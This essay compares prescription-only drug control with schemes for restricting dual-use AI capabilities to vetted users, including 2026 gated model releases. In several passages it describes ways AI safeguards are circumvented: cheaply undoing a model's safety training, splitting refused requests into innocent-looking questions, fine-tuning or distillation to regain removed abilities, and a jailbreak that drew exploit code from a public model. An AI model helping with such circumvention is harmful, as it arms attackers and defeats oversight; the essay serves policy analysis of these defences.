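# Prescription-only drug access as a model for restricting access to dangerous AI

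## How does prescription-only supply work, and how well has it worked?

A prescription-only medicine is one that a pharmacy may lawfully supply only on the order of a licensed practitioner, usually a doctor. This is less restrictive than a ban but more restrictive than an open market, because anyone might get the drug but a professional has to agree first. Some AI systems raise a similar problem because they have dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that serve both legitimate work and serious harm. For example, a model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it. Researchers and AI companies have looked for ways to give such capabilities only to approved users, which is generally called gated access. Drug control offers more than a century of experience with the same idea, and economists have measured a fair amount of it.

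### Approval and prescription status

Two separate decisions control access to medicines. Approval determines whether a company may sell a drug at all. In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes that decision, and no new drug may go on the market without it. Prescription status determines who may get the drug once it is on sale. Americans needed a prescription for the painkiller ibuprofen until 1984, and since then they have been able to buy it off the shelf. Status can also become stricter. In 2010 Mississippi began to require a prescription for cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine because people were using them to make methamphetamine, although the medicines were still just as safe for people with colds.

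Prescription-only status in the United States began almost by accident. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required labels that told consumers how to use a drug safely, but contained nothing about prescriptions. According to the economist Sam Peltzman's *By Prescription Only ... or Occasionally?*, the FDA then ruled that nobody could write an adequate label for some drugs, and that companies could sell those drugs only to people with a doctor's prescription. For the next thirteen years, manufacturers largely decided which of their products fell under the ruling, so one company might sell a drug over the counter while another sold it only on prescription.

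Congress replaced this with a legal test in the Durham-Humphrey Amendment of 1951, whose sponsors had both worked as pharmacists. A drug needs a prescription if it is unsafe to use without a licensed practitioner's supervision because of its toxicity or other potential for harm, the method of its use, or the "collateral measures" its use requires, such as blood tests. It also needs one if the FDA's approval limits it to use under professional supervision. The original text listed habit-forming drugs as well.

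This is mostly a test of danger to the patient. The United States has a second body of law to address the risk that patients will sell their drugs to other people.

### One opioid from factory to patient

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sets extra rules on who may make, hold and supply controlled substances, the drugs that Congress or the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) has placed in a legal schedule because of their potential for abuse. The DEA has estimated that these drugs account for only 10 to 11 percent of American prescriptions. The extra rules exist largely to stop diversion, in which a lawfully supplied drug passes to someone not entitled to it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), a legal overview for members of Congress, the aim is a "closed system" in which only authorized people handle the drug. Oxycodone,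 the opioid in the painkiller OxyContin, passes through every stage of this system.

The first step is to classify a drug into one of five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with no accepted medical use, such as heroin, and only federally approved researchers may work with them. Schedule II is for drugs, such as oxycodone, that have a medical use but also a high potential for abuse and severe dependence. Before the DEA schedules a drug, it must ask the Department of Health and Human Services for a scientific and medical evaluation, which the FDA prepares. The DEA must accept the scientific findings, and it cannot schedule the drug if the health officials recommend against control. In *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers*, Mason Marks (2025) argued that this division of labor has collapsed because health officials often defer to the DEA on questions that Congress gave to them.

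The process is also slow. Plaintiffs in a 2019 court case documented that petitions to reclassify a drug took about nine years on average to be decided. In an emergency, however, the DEA can put a substance into Schedule I on 30 days' notice for two years, with a possible one-year extension. It has used this power against a whole class of chemical variants of the opioid fentanyl.

A company that wants to make oxycodone must register with the DEA every year. The DEA sets a national production quota for the drug and a share for each manufacturer. For certain opioids, it must also estimate how much is diverted from the legal supply and lower the quota to match. The manufacturer keeps its stock in a safe or vault and sells to a registered distributor, which sells to a registered pharmacy. Each sale requires a written order from the buyer, with a copy to the DEA. Manufacturers and distributors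 must also look for and report suspicious orders, meaning those that are unusual in size or frequency or that break a buyer's normal pattern.

A patient gets oxycodone through a doctor, who needs a state license and a DEA registration and may prescribe it only for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. A pharmacist fills the prescription under a separate registration and also has a legal duty to make sure it is genuine. Oxycodone is a Schedule II drug, so the pharmacist can't refill the prescription, and the patient has to go back to the doctor for more. Registrants take an inventory every two years and keep records that the DEA can inspect. Patients don't have to register, take inventories or keep records. Once they take the tablets home, the DEA treats the tablets as outside the closed system, and the records end.

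A registrant who breaks the rules can lose the registration, and with it the right to handle any controlled drug. Most breaches of the registration rules are not crimes, but supplying a controlled drug outside the system is trafficking, which can bring a long prison sentence. A doctor who knowingly prescribes a controlled drug without a medical purpose is also guilty of trafficking.

Six parts of this machinery matter for any comparison with AI:

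1. Classification by hazard: an official body sorts drugs by the harm they can do, and the rules follow from the sorting.
2. A licensed gatekeeper, the person or body that decides whether a given user may have the restricted thing. For oxycodone this is a doctor, who has a license to lose.
3. A stated purpose. The doctor approves a drug for a condition, and approval for one use does not carry over to another.
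4. A separate supplier. The person who says yes is normally not the one who makes the sale.
5. An audit trail, which lets an investigator follow the drug from the factory to the last registered hands.
6. Revocation of the right to prescribe or supply.

Production quotas belong to the system as well, but they depend on counting pills.

Some of the same controls apply to other hazardous goods. Regulation 2019/1148, in force across the European Union since February 2021, bars shops from selling the public certain explosives precursors above fixed concentrations, such as hydrogen peroxide stronger than 12 percent. A member state may license individuals to buy somewhat stronger solutions after considering their need, intended use, storage and criminal record. Businesses need no license, but the seller must check their identity, trade and intended use, keep the information for 18 months, and report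 suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The seller therefore decides whether to supply a professional buyer, and loses a sale by refusing. Companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA are in the same position.

Doctors already prescribe some software. In 2017 the FDA authorized reSET, a smartphone app that provides therapy for substance use disorder and that patients could get only through a clinician. In 2020 it authorized EndeavorRx, a prescription video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, and in 2024 it cleared an over-the-counter version for adults.

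### Prescription rules and poisoning deaths

The best-known study of whether fewer people poison themselves when strong drugs require a prescription, *The Health Effects of Mandatory Prescriptions* (Peltzman, 1987), found the opposite. It compared middle-income countries in the 1970s, nine that enforced their prescription laws, including Argentina, Spain and Japan, and thirteen that had such laws but did not enforce them, including Chile, Mexico and Thailand. Chilean pharmacies even displayed prescription drugs in the window as the sale item of the week.

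Deaths from infectious disease were four times as high where pharmacies sold antibiotics freely, but those countries were also poorer, and once Peltzman adjusted for income and other factors the difference was no longer statistically significant. He also found that enforcing prescription rules raised poisoning deaths by 50 to 100 percent. His explanation is that people who treat themselves tend to be cautious and buy something mild, while a prescription rule sends more of them to a doctor, who reassures them about stronger drugs and prescribes one. The doctor's advice makes the strong drug safer, but not necessarily safer than the mild one the patient would have bought alone. Total drug consumption was about the same in the two groups of countries, but enforcement raised consumption of the potent, prescription-type drugs by more than half.

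I would not lean on the poisoning figure, and an honest reader of the study has reason to hesitate.

The raw poisoning rates in the two groups were about equal. The gap appears only after adjusting for income, which assumes that the richer, enforcing countries ought to have had fewer poisonings. With 22 places in the sample, the result depends heavily on that adjustment. Countries that enforce pharmacy law probably also keep better death records, which would make their poisoning rates look higher. Peltzman called the evidence "crude and tentative". The consumption finding is more useful because it shows that a gatekeeper's approval can increase use of the restricted product.

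American data are more mixed. Anca Cotet and Daniel Benjamin studied rules that require a doctor to examine a patient in person before prescribing, and The Incidental Economist's *Deadly physical examination requirements* reproduces their main estimates. Deaths from injury, where they expected to see the effects of illegal access, fell by 6.7 percent, or 2.5 per 100,000 people. Deaths from disease rose by only 1 percent, but because disease kills far more people, this came to 8.5 extra deaths per 100,000. The increase was larger in rural areas and where doctors were scarce. On these estimates, the rules reduced harm from illegal access, as intended, but caused more deaths than they prevented.

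The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress should deny the FDA any power to require prescriptions, because fear of lawsuits would lead manufacturers to demand a doctor's authorization for unusually dangerous drugs anyway. That may be right when the drug harms the buyer, who can sue, but it seems less likely to work when the buyer resells the drug or turns it into something else.

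### Methamphetamine and its ingredients

Methamphetamine makers need ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which only large industrial plants can produce, so supply can be restricted at a few sources. In mid-1995 the DEA shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors used nationally. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) found that the price of methamphetamine then tripled and its purity fell from 90 percent to 20 percent. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50 percent, treatment admissions by 35 percent, and use among people under arrest by 55 percent. The paper found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

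The price then returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly returned to theirs within eighteen. Dobkin and Nicosia called the disruption possibly the DEA's greatest success in cutting the supply of a major illicit drug, and attributed it to the highly concentrated input market. Adam Shostack's blog post *It's hard to change a market* quotes the passage.

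Later controls were more like those at a pharmacy counter. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines containing methamphetamine precursors, with purchase limits, identity checks, logbooks and locked cabinets. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared states that adopted the laws early with those that adopted them later. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine labs by 36 percent. But prices did not rise, and positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients did not fall, most likely because imports from Mexico replaced the lost production.

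The same paper describes how producers used loopholes in a series of laws. Each law worked only on the form of the chemical it named. When Congress regulated bulk powder in 1988, producers moved to tablets. Congress restricted ephedrine tablets in 1993 and larger sales of other products in 1996, but it exempted blister packs, so producers bought those.

Mississippi's 2010 prescription rule went further than logbooks. *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs* (Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker, 2014) estimates the rule's effect by comparing the state with a weighted average of other places that had matched its earlier trend. Over two years police seized 1,209 small labs in Mississippi, compared with an estimated 3,500 without the law, a reduction of 65 percent. The price of methamphetamine did not change. About 80 percent of the American supply came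 from Mexico, and a small lab makes at most 200 doses in a batch. Fewer labs still mean fewer fires, burns and toxic cleanups, but these are a small part of the drug's cost to the country.

### OxyContin and heroin

Drug users can also substitute, switching to an uncontrolled alternative when a controlled drug becomes hard to get. The standard example is OxyContin, a tablet that releases a large dose of oxycodone over twelve hours. People who crushed it got the whole dose at once. In 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced it with a version that is hard to crush or dissolve. The episode shows what happens when a widely diverted drug suddenly becomes much less useful to the people misusing it, but it doesn't test prescription rules themselves, because OxyContin was prescription-only before and after the change.

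*Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) compared states with different rates of OxyContin misuse. Before the change, the share of people who reported misusing the drug in the past year ranged from 0.26 percent in Illinois to 1.15 percent in Rhode Island. High-misuse and low-misuse states had nearly identical levels and trends in heroin deaths before 2010. Starting in the year after the change, heroin deaths rose most where misuse had been most common, as would be expected if the new tablet drove people to heroin. Each percentage-point drop in misuse was associated with 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Extending this to the whole country, Alpert and colleagues attributed as much as 80 percent of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013 to the new tablet. Total overdose deaths did not change, because the extra heroin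 deaths roughly offset any fall in deaths from other opioids.

The result held after excluding Florida, which was cracking down on rogue clinics at the time, and after controlling for state prescription databases. Misuse of OxyContin predicted the rise in heroin deaths, while misuse of painkillers in general did not. Evans, Lieber and Power reached a similar conclusion from the timing in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*. Opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010, and heroin deaths began to climb the following month.

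Not everyone accepts that the reformulation of OxyContin caused the switch to heroin. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* describes earlier findings as mixed and cites work that dates the switch to before 2010. Alpert and colleagues acknowledge that heroin deaths rose slightly from 2007, but point out that this cannot explain so sharp a break in 2010. The longer-run effect looks worse than a one-for-one switch between drugs. In *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2020) found that deaths from fentanyl and cocaine later rose disproportionately in states more exposed to the reformulation, and that the move to illegal markets raised the overall overdose rate.

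### Pill mills

Sometimes the gatekeepers sold access. Pill mills were clinics whose doctors prescribed opioids to almost anyone who paid. At American Pain in South Florida, which federal agents raided in 2010, licensed doctors saw patients in quick succession and the clinic sold them oxycodone on the spot. Its owner, Christopher George, had no medical training. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 98 of the 100 American doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone directly from their offices that year were in Florida. Because these clinics both prescribed and sold the drug, no independent pharmacist could refuse to fill a prescription. Distributors have to report their oxycodone deliveries to the DEA, which created an audit trail, but for years nobody acted on it forcefully enough.

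By then, many people were getting OxyContin without a legitimate prescription. The review *Opioids and Chronic Pain* cites a 2007 study of 27,816 people entering addiction treatment, in which 78 percent of those who had used OxyContin said it had not been prescribed to them for a medical reason. The review also argues that states acted against pill mills too late, when a large number of people were already addicted, and that many of them then lost their supply.

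Florida's response is nonetheless the best evidence that repairing a failing prescription system can help. In 2011 the state barred most doctors from dispensing the stronger opioids from their own offices, which again separated prescribing from supply, and police closed many clinics. Between 2010 and 2012 the state's death rate from oxycodone overdoses fell by 52 percent and its total number of overdose deaths fell by 17 percent, so people switching to other drugs cannot have cancelled the whole gain in those years. But Florida was an extreme case. Robert Kaestner, summarizing work with Engy Ziedan for the Cato Institute (2020), found that prescription databases and pill-mill laws across the states had a significant effect on opioid sales but no effect on deaths that he could distinguish from chance.

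Patients who need a drug can mostly still get it under prescription-only supply, which would not be true under a ban. White (2019), in *Essays in Health Economics*, found that prescription monitoring reduced opioid use outside hospitals with only modest effects on pain management, and saw some signs that doctors were targeting the drugs better. The controls most affect small operators, such as people who made methamphetamine at home using cold tablets from the local pharmacy. They do much less to stop a strongly motivated buyer who can turn to another supplier.

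## How would AI capabilities be restricted to vetted users?

Drugs are physical goods that can be kept locked up until a registered person releases them. An AI model is a computer file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Restricting a model to vetted users therefore requires a way to let them use it without giving them the file, as well as a way to vet them.

### From central access to structured access

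*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by Miles Brundage and colleagues, describes central access licensing, in which the developer keeps the code in its own data centers, and users send requests over the internet and accept terms of use. Companies already offered image recognition this way. The developer could limit the speed of use, which would hamper attacks that depend on volume, such as automated phishing emails. It would also have clear legal recourse against anyone who broke the terms.

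Users did not have to qualify for this kind of access, but another proposal in the same report would have developers share especially hazardous capabilities, such as automated hacking, only with organizations that met certain criteria. These might include having established security routines or agreeing to random inspections. Brundage and colleagues also warned that central access might let outsiders reconstruct a model from its answers and would give a few organizations a great deal of power.

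Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) developed the idea into a general scheme, in which people use an AI system through controlled, arm's length access and cannot copy or alter it. The argument starts from the fact that a trained model is both information and a tool. People can inspect, copy and share its weights, which are the numbers that training produces. On a suitable computer, the weights also work as a tool that can write an essay or sort social media posts. A developer can let people use the tool while withholding the information.

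The alternative is to publish some of the information and hold back the rest. Shevlane objects that this doesn't work for practical know-how, because users either know too little to run the model at all or enough to do what they like with it. Microsoft researchers tried this approach with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, but determined users could find substitute code online. A developer also cannot take information back, or reliably stop the first recipients from sharing it.

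Structured access needs two kinds of control. One kind is use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what. A developer can build these into the software or into the procedure for getting access. For example, a company that does not want its language model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, which is a software control. It could also vet its customers and turn away anyone who plans to use the model for diagnosis, which is a procedural control. A prescription requirement is also procedural, because it leaves the drug itself unchanged.

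Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from getting around the use controls. Without them, a user could fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) until it regained an ability the developer had removed. Someone else could copy the model's abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on its outputs.

Both kinds of control are easier to enforce when the model stays on the developer's servers. Users then reach it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. The developer can see the requests, limit their number, change the rules and close accounts. For its language model GPT-3, OpenAI treated keyword extraction as generally safe, banned spam, and judged social media posts case by case.

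Once a model runs on a user's own computer, the developer has to rely mostly on protections inside the file. Shevlane describes several, such as encrypting the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, but considers use much harder to control when the model runs locally. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and removing its safeguards is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing.

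Hosting makes research harder for outsiders, who cannot directly examine the model's internals. Shevlane suggests that they could do some of this work remotely, for instance by sending the developer an analysis program to run on the model. Hosting also leaves the developer to judge its own customers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane raised the option of having a neutral third party make these decisions, which would separate approval from supply much as the law separates doctors from pharmacies.

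Besides the keycard, Shevlane draws comparisons with laboratories that screen orders for synthetic DNA and with laws that forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors, but not with drugs. The drug comparison appears in less formal writing. Sam Rogers, in *Too potent to ship*, a 2026 newsletter of workplace advice, compared Anthropic's decision to give its model Claude Mythos Preview only to a small set of partners with the locked cabinet for Schedule II drugs in a research pharmacy, where staff sign for deliveries and two people sign a log each time the cabinet is opened.

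Rogers's cabinet comparison is weak. A cabinet covers only the storage of drugs, and Rogers's version has no independent doctor who examines the patient and no outside pharmacist who can refuse the order. Anthropic made the model, chose the partners and supplied it to them. Detailed schemes have mostly borrowed from banks and DNA companies instead.

### Know-your-customer checks

In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a supplier verifies who a customer is and, often, what the customer intends to do. In AI, companies that rent out computing power and companies that offer finished models could both run these checks.

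Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that companies selling computing power should check their customers. They wanted the US government to set a threshold of computing power that would cover only the training of the most advanced models, and to adjust it over time. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers.

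In January 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report certain transactions that could lead to the training of AI models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS*, 2024). AGORA's entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as not enacted.

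Congress has since turned to export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips to countries such as China but generally not their rental over the internet. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House voted 369 to 22 in January to let the Commerce Department regulate remote access as well. The bill was still waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* warns that the Senate text would cover customers who rent bare machines to train a model but not those who train one on a managed platform. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a separate bill, introduced in June, that would allow but not require cloud companies to report suspected misuse.

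These measures mainly concern who can build a powerful model, and they resemble the controls on methamphetamine ingredients more than a prescription. They do not apply to someone who opens an account with an existing model and asks it for help with an attack.

Only the model provider can check the person seeking access. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a review of both the intended use and the user. Applicants would submit a statement of their plans, as scientists at many universities already do before dual-use experiments. The provider would also ask for government identification, check applicants against lists of known terrorists, and look through their past queries.

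The review would continue after approval. Banks watch for sudden jumps in activity, changes in who owns an account and connections from sanctioned countries, and an AI company could do the same. A change of owner may be a sign of diversion. The company would also penalize attempts to avoid monitoring. Bank customers used to split up large transactions to stay below $10,000 a day, the level at which banks must file a report, so lawmakers made the splitting itself a crime.

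As long as a model stays on the AI company's servers, the company can compare each request with the purpose the user gave. This gives it an advantage over a doctor, who cannot see what patients do with their tablets at home.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang present know-your-customer (KYC) checks as a way to avoid restricting science too much, since virologists have legitimate reasons to ask about pathogens. They expect the checks to deter some attackers, and would let companies cut off users who try to bypass a model's safeguards. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also recommends tying access to verified users and purposes, but only alongside other safeguards, because people can get around access controls and human review can become a formality.

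### One model for two groups

A company could restrict a dual-use capability to verified users by running two versions of a model and removing the capability from the public one. Or it could run a single version and check a user's permission only when a request involves the capability, so most people would never notice the check.

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) illustrates the permission check with a virology question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. A vaccine researcher might ask this, but so might someone who wants to alter a virus to escape immunity. A filter that checks only the text can't tell which of them is asking. Attackers can exploit this by splitting a request the model would refuse into a series of ordinary-looking questions.

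In Wybitul's scheme, experts first sort the subject into categories. Basic biology is open to everyone, laboratory protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the virologist asks the question, the system classifies the model's output as high-risk and checks the virologist's account for a certificate. The virologist then receives either the answer or, if the certificate is missing, a message explaining which one is needed. When the classification is uncertain, the system could allow the answer but keep a more detailed log.

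An online identity check costs less than $2 per user and is mainly useful for discouraging misuse and leaving a trail for investigators. A certificate gives stronger evidence because an outside body has already assessed the holder. However, it shows that the holder is qualified to handle dangerous pathogens, not that they mean well.

Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries, compared with the roughly 0.5 percent that an existing safety filter wrongly refuses. Most users would notice nothing, but a virologist without the right certificate would face the check repeatedly throughout the day.

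The scheme is easiest to justify for questions that models currently refuse, because verification would let legitimate users get answers. Adding a check to questions that models currently answer would make legitimate use harder, and some harmful projects may require only knowledge that harmless work also needs. The scheme is also untested. Wybitul names several ways to classify outputs by risk, but none had been validated for that purpose.

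In cybersecurity, gated access is also meant to give defenders a lead over attackers. Under differential access, a developer considers how dangerous a capability is, how much everyone else's security depends on a given group of defenders, and how safely that group could handle the capability. The developer offers low-risk capabilities to everyone and may actively promote them. It gives riskier ones to vetted groups, such as security researchers who look for flaws in widely used open-source software.

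A single operator, such as a government, might keep the riskiest capabilities to itself and use them to test other organizations' defenses on their behalf. A hospital, for example, could learn where its network was weak without having access to the tool that found the weaknesses. Hospitals handle anesthetics similarly, giving them to patients on the premises and never sending the drugs home with them. This arrangement suits organizations that badly need protection but lack the staff to run a dangerous tool safely.

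### Risk levels and DNA orders

Some of the most specific rules on who gets access are for biological AI tools, which are models trained on biological data to make predictions or designs. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), sets out a form of tiered access with four risk levels, each with its own vetting and permitted uses.

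| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of many organisms' proteins or genes, with no laboratory validation | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Such users, if they have a reason to use the tool | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
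| 4, high | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Such users, if they have a specific project that needs the tool | Such users, if they have a reason to use the tool |

At level 2 and above, API users face one step less vetting than people who download the model, because the host can monitor them and keep the safeguards in place. An institutional email address may be enough to show an affiliation. To confirm that a user has a reason for access, the developer might hold a video call or check government identification, and then look for publications or other links to the scientific community. To confirm a specific project, it might ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

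Carter and Butchello modeled these checks on those used by companies that make DNA to order. They compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. A customer who orders a harmless sequence needs little more than an institutional affiliation, but if the sequence resembles a pathogen's, the company checks more closely and often requires signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. The NTI framework includes no check this strict, which is reasonable because a DNA company ships physical material, while an AI tool supplies only a design.

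A dangerous design has to pass a second check, DNA screening, before anyone can build it with purchased DNA. Software flaws found by an AI model face no equivalent check, so vetting cybersecurity users is more important. DNA screening can also be evaded. Microsoft researchers studied whether AI tools could disguise dangerous sequences from screening, and judged some of their data and tools risky enough to put under tiered access.

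The framework also has practical problems. Tests of legitimacy tend to favor well-funded, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Small laboratories that build these tools may not have the staff to vet every user. Decisions about access also depend on the good-faith judgment of whoever runs the tool.

Toh and Jain would give regulating bodies more of that responsibility. They propose an open tier for learning, a tier for research and development in which identity checks tighten as capability rises, and a tier for the most advanced systems that only vetted organizations could use. An independent body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the domain it works in, and its intended use and safety record. Each rating would correspond to one of the three tiers, and the system would go into the most restrictive of them,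 so a company could not get a highly capable model into the open tier by calling it educational.

Toh and Jain's proposal is closer to drug scheduling than the others are, although they do not mention drugs. Their mathematics also requires access to narrow as capability rises but does not determine how quickly, so the regulator would still have to choose the cutoffs.

### The cost of vetting errors

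Any vetting process will make mistakes, and because attackers are rare, most of the people it rejects can be legitimate users. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 people apply to use a dual-use capability and 10 of them are malicious. If vetting rejects 90 percent of the malicious applicants and 5 percent of the others, it stops nine attackers and admits one. It also refuses about 5,000 legitimate users, or roughly 555 for every attacker it stops.

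Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the capability can do. If an attacker could at worst break into a few websites, turning away 5,000 people who might have repaired such sites could easily do more harm than good. Refusing that many people would be justified if one attacker could start a pandemic, but admitting even one attacker would then be a disaster.

Attackers can also reapply after being rejected. If each application had an independent 10 percent chance of success, someone who applied ten times under different names would have about a 65 percent chance of getting in at least once. After admission, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the roughly 95,000 approved users would raise about 950 false alarms in the search for one attacker.

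### How the proposals match drug control

Most of the six parts of drug control have some counterpart in these proposals. The weakest match is the independence of the gatekeeper, because the company that approves users would usually also sell them access.

| Part of drug control | Closest AI proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Classification by hazard | Risk levels (Carter and Butchello); tiers (Toh and Jain) | No official schedule; developers would often rate their own tools |
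| Licensed gatekeeper | Review by the model provider (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*) | The provider has no license to lose |
| Stated purpose | Statement of intended use; proof of a specific project | The provider can compare later requests with the purpose |
| Separate supplier | Neutral third party (Shevlane) | Optional, and absent from most of the schemes |
| Audit trail | Logs of requests to a hosted model | Logs cover the use itself, but end if the user downloads the model |
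| Revocation | Closing the user's account | Falls on the user; drug control revokes the prescriber's or supplier's registration |

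## What happened when AI companies restricted access in 2026?

In spring 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model with unusual hacking skill only to approved users. The companies chose those users in quite different ways, and by summer the US government was choosing some of them too.

### Partners and applicants

On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners that would use the model for defensive work, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic also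 gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as they could before attackers had an equally capable model.

Anthropic picked partners largely by how much damage an attack on them would do. It added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries on June 2, and its announcement, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it leaves out nearly all of the hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers that Anthropic estimates there will probably need the most advanced security tools.

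OpenAI let people apply for access through Trusted Access for Cyber, a program it had started in February. On April 14 it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Applicants who passed an identity check got existing models with fewer refusals. Those in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less and to analyze compiled software without its source code. OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria, such as know-your-customer checks, which it could automate over time.

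Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's approach as a move from restricting what models can do toward verifying who uses them. It differed less from Anthropic's approach at the highest level of access, because OpenAI also began by giving GPT-5.4-Cyber only to a limited set of vetted security companies, organizations and researchers.

Two days later OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a biology model for drug discovery and related research, only to qualified business customers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), an organization had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff in a secure environment. OpenAI opened the program to eligible organizations worldwide in September. The organization does much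 of the vetting, since it decides which of its scientists get an account. A researcher who doesn't work for an eligible organization cannot get access.

By May, OpenAI had three levels of access to its next model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares them on one task. When a user asks for code that demonstrates a publicly known flaw, the default model refuses and offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for affected versions. For a verified user, GPT-5.5 writes the demonstration and tests it locally, but only GPT-5.5-Cyber will run it against a live system. OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. The public was therefore already using a model with nearly the same skills, and filters limited what it would do.

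### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic made the same arrangement explicit on June 9, when it released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that an older model, Opus 4.8, answered when Fable users asked about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology.

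The switch depends on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of danger. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who slightly fooled a classifier would still be far from getting anything dangerous. Anthropic conceded to Fortune that this would block some benign work (Nolan, 2026). The safeguards were triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to VKTR. That average covers all users, and security professionals presumably triggered them far more often.

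The public version was therefore safe only as long as the filter worked. Anthropic warned at the launch that no model was likely to be fully resistant to jailbreaks, the techniques that get around a model's safeguards. Three days later, the government acted on a report of a jailbreak.

### The government as gatekeeper

The US government had already begun to build a review process. An executive order of June 2 told national security agencies to design a secret test of AI models' hacking ability. According to *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, developers could volunteer a model for review, give the government up to 30 days with it before release, and help select the "trusted partners" who would get it early.

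On June 12 the Commerce Department used a different power, sending Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. A supplier must know who its users are to enforce such a rule, and Anthropic knew little about most of Fable's users.

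The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic responded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and also found no risk beyond what other public models already posed.

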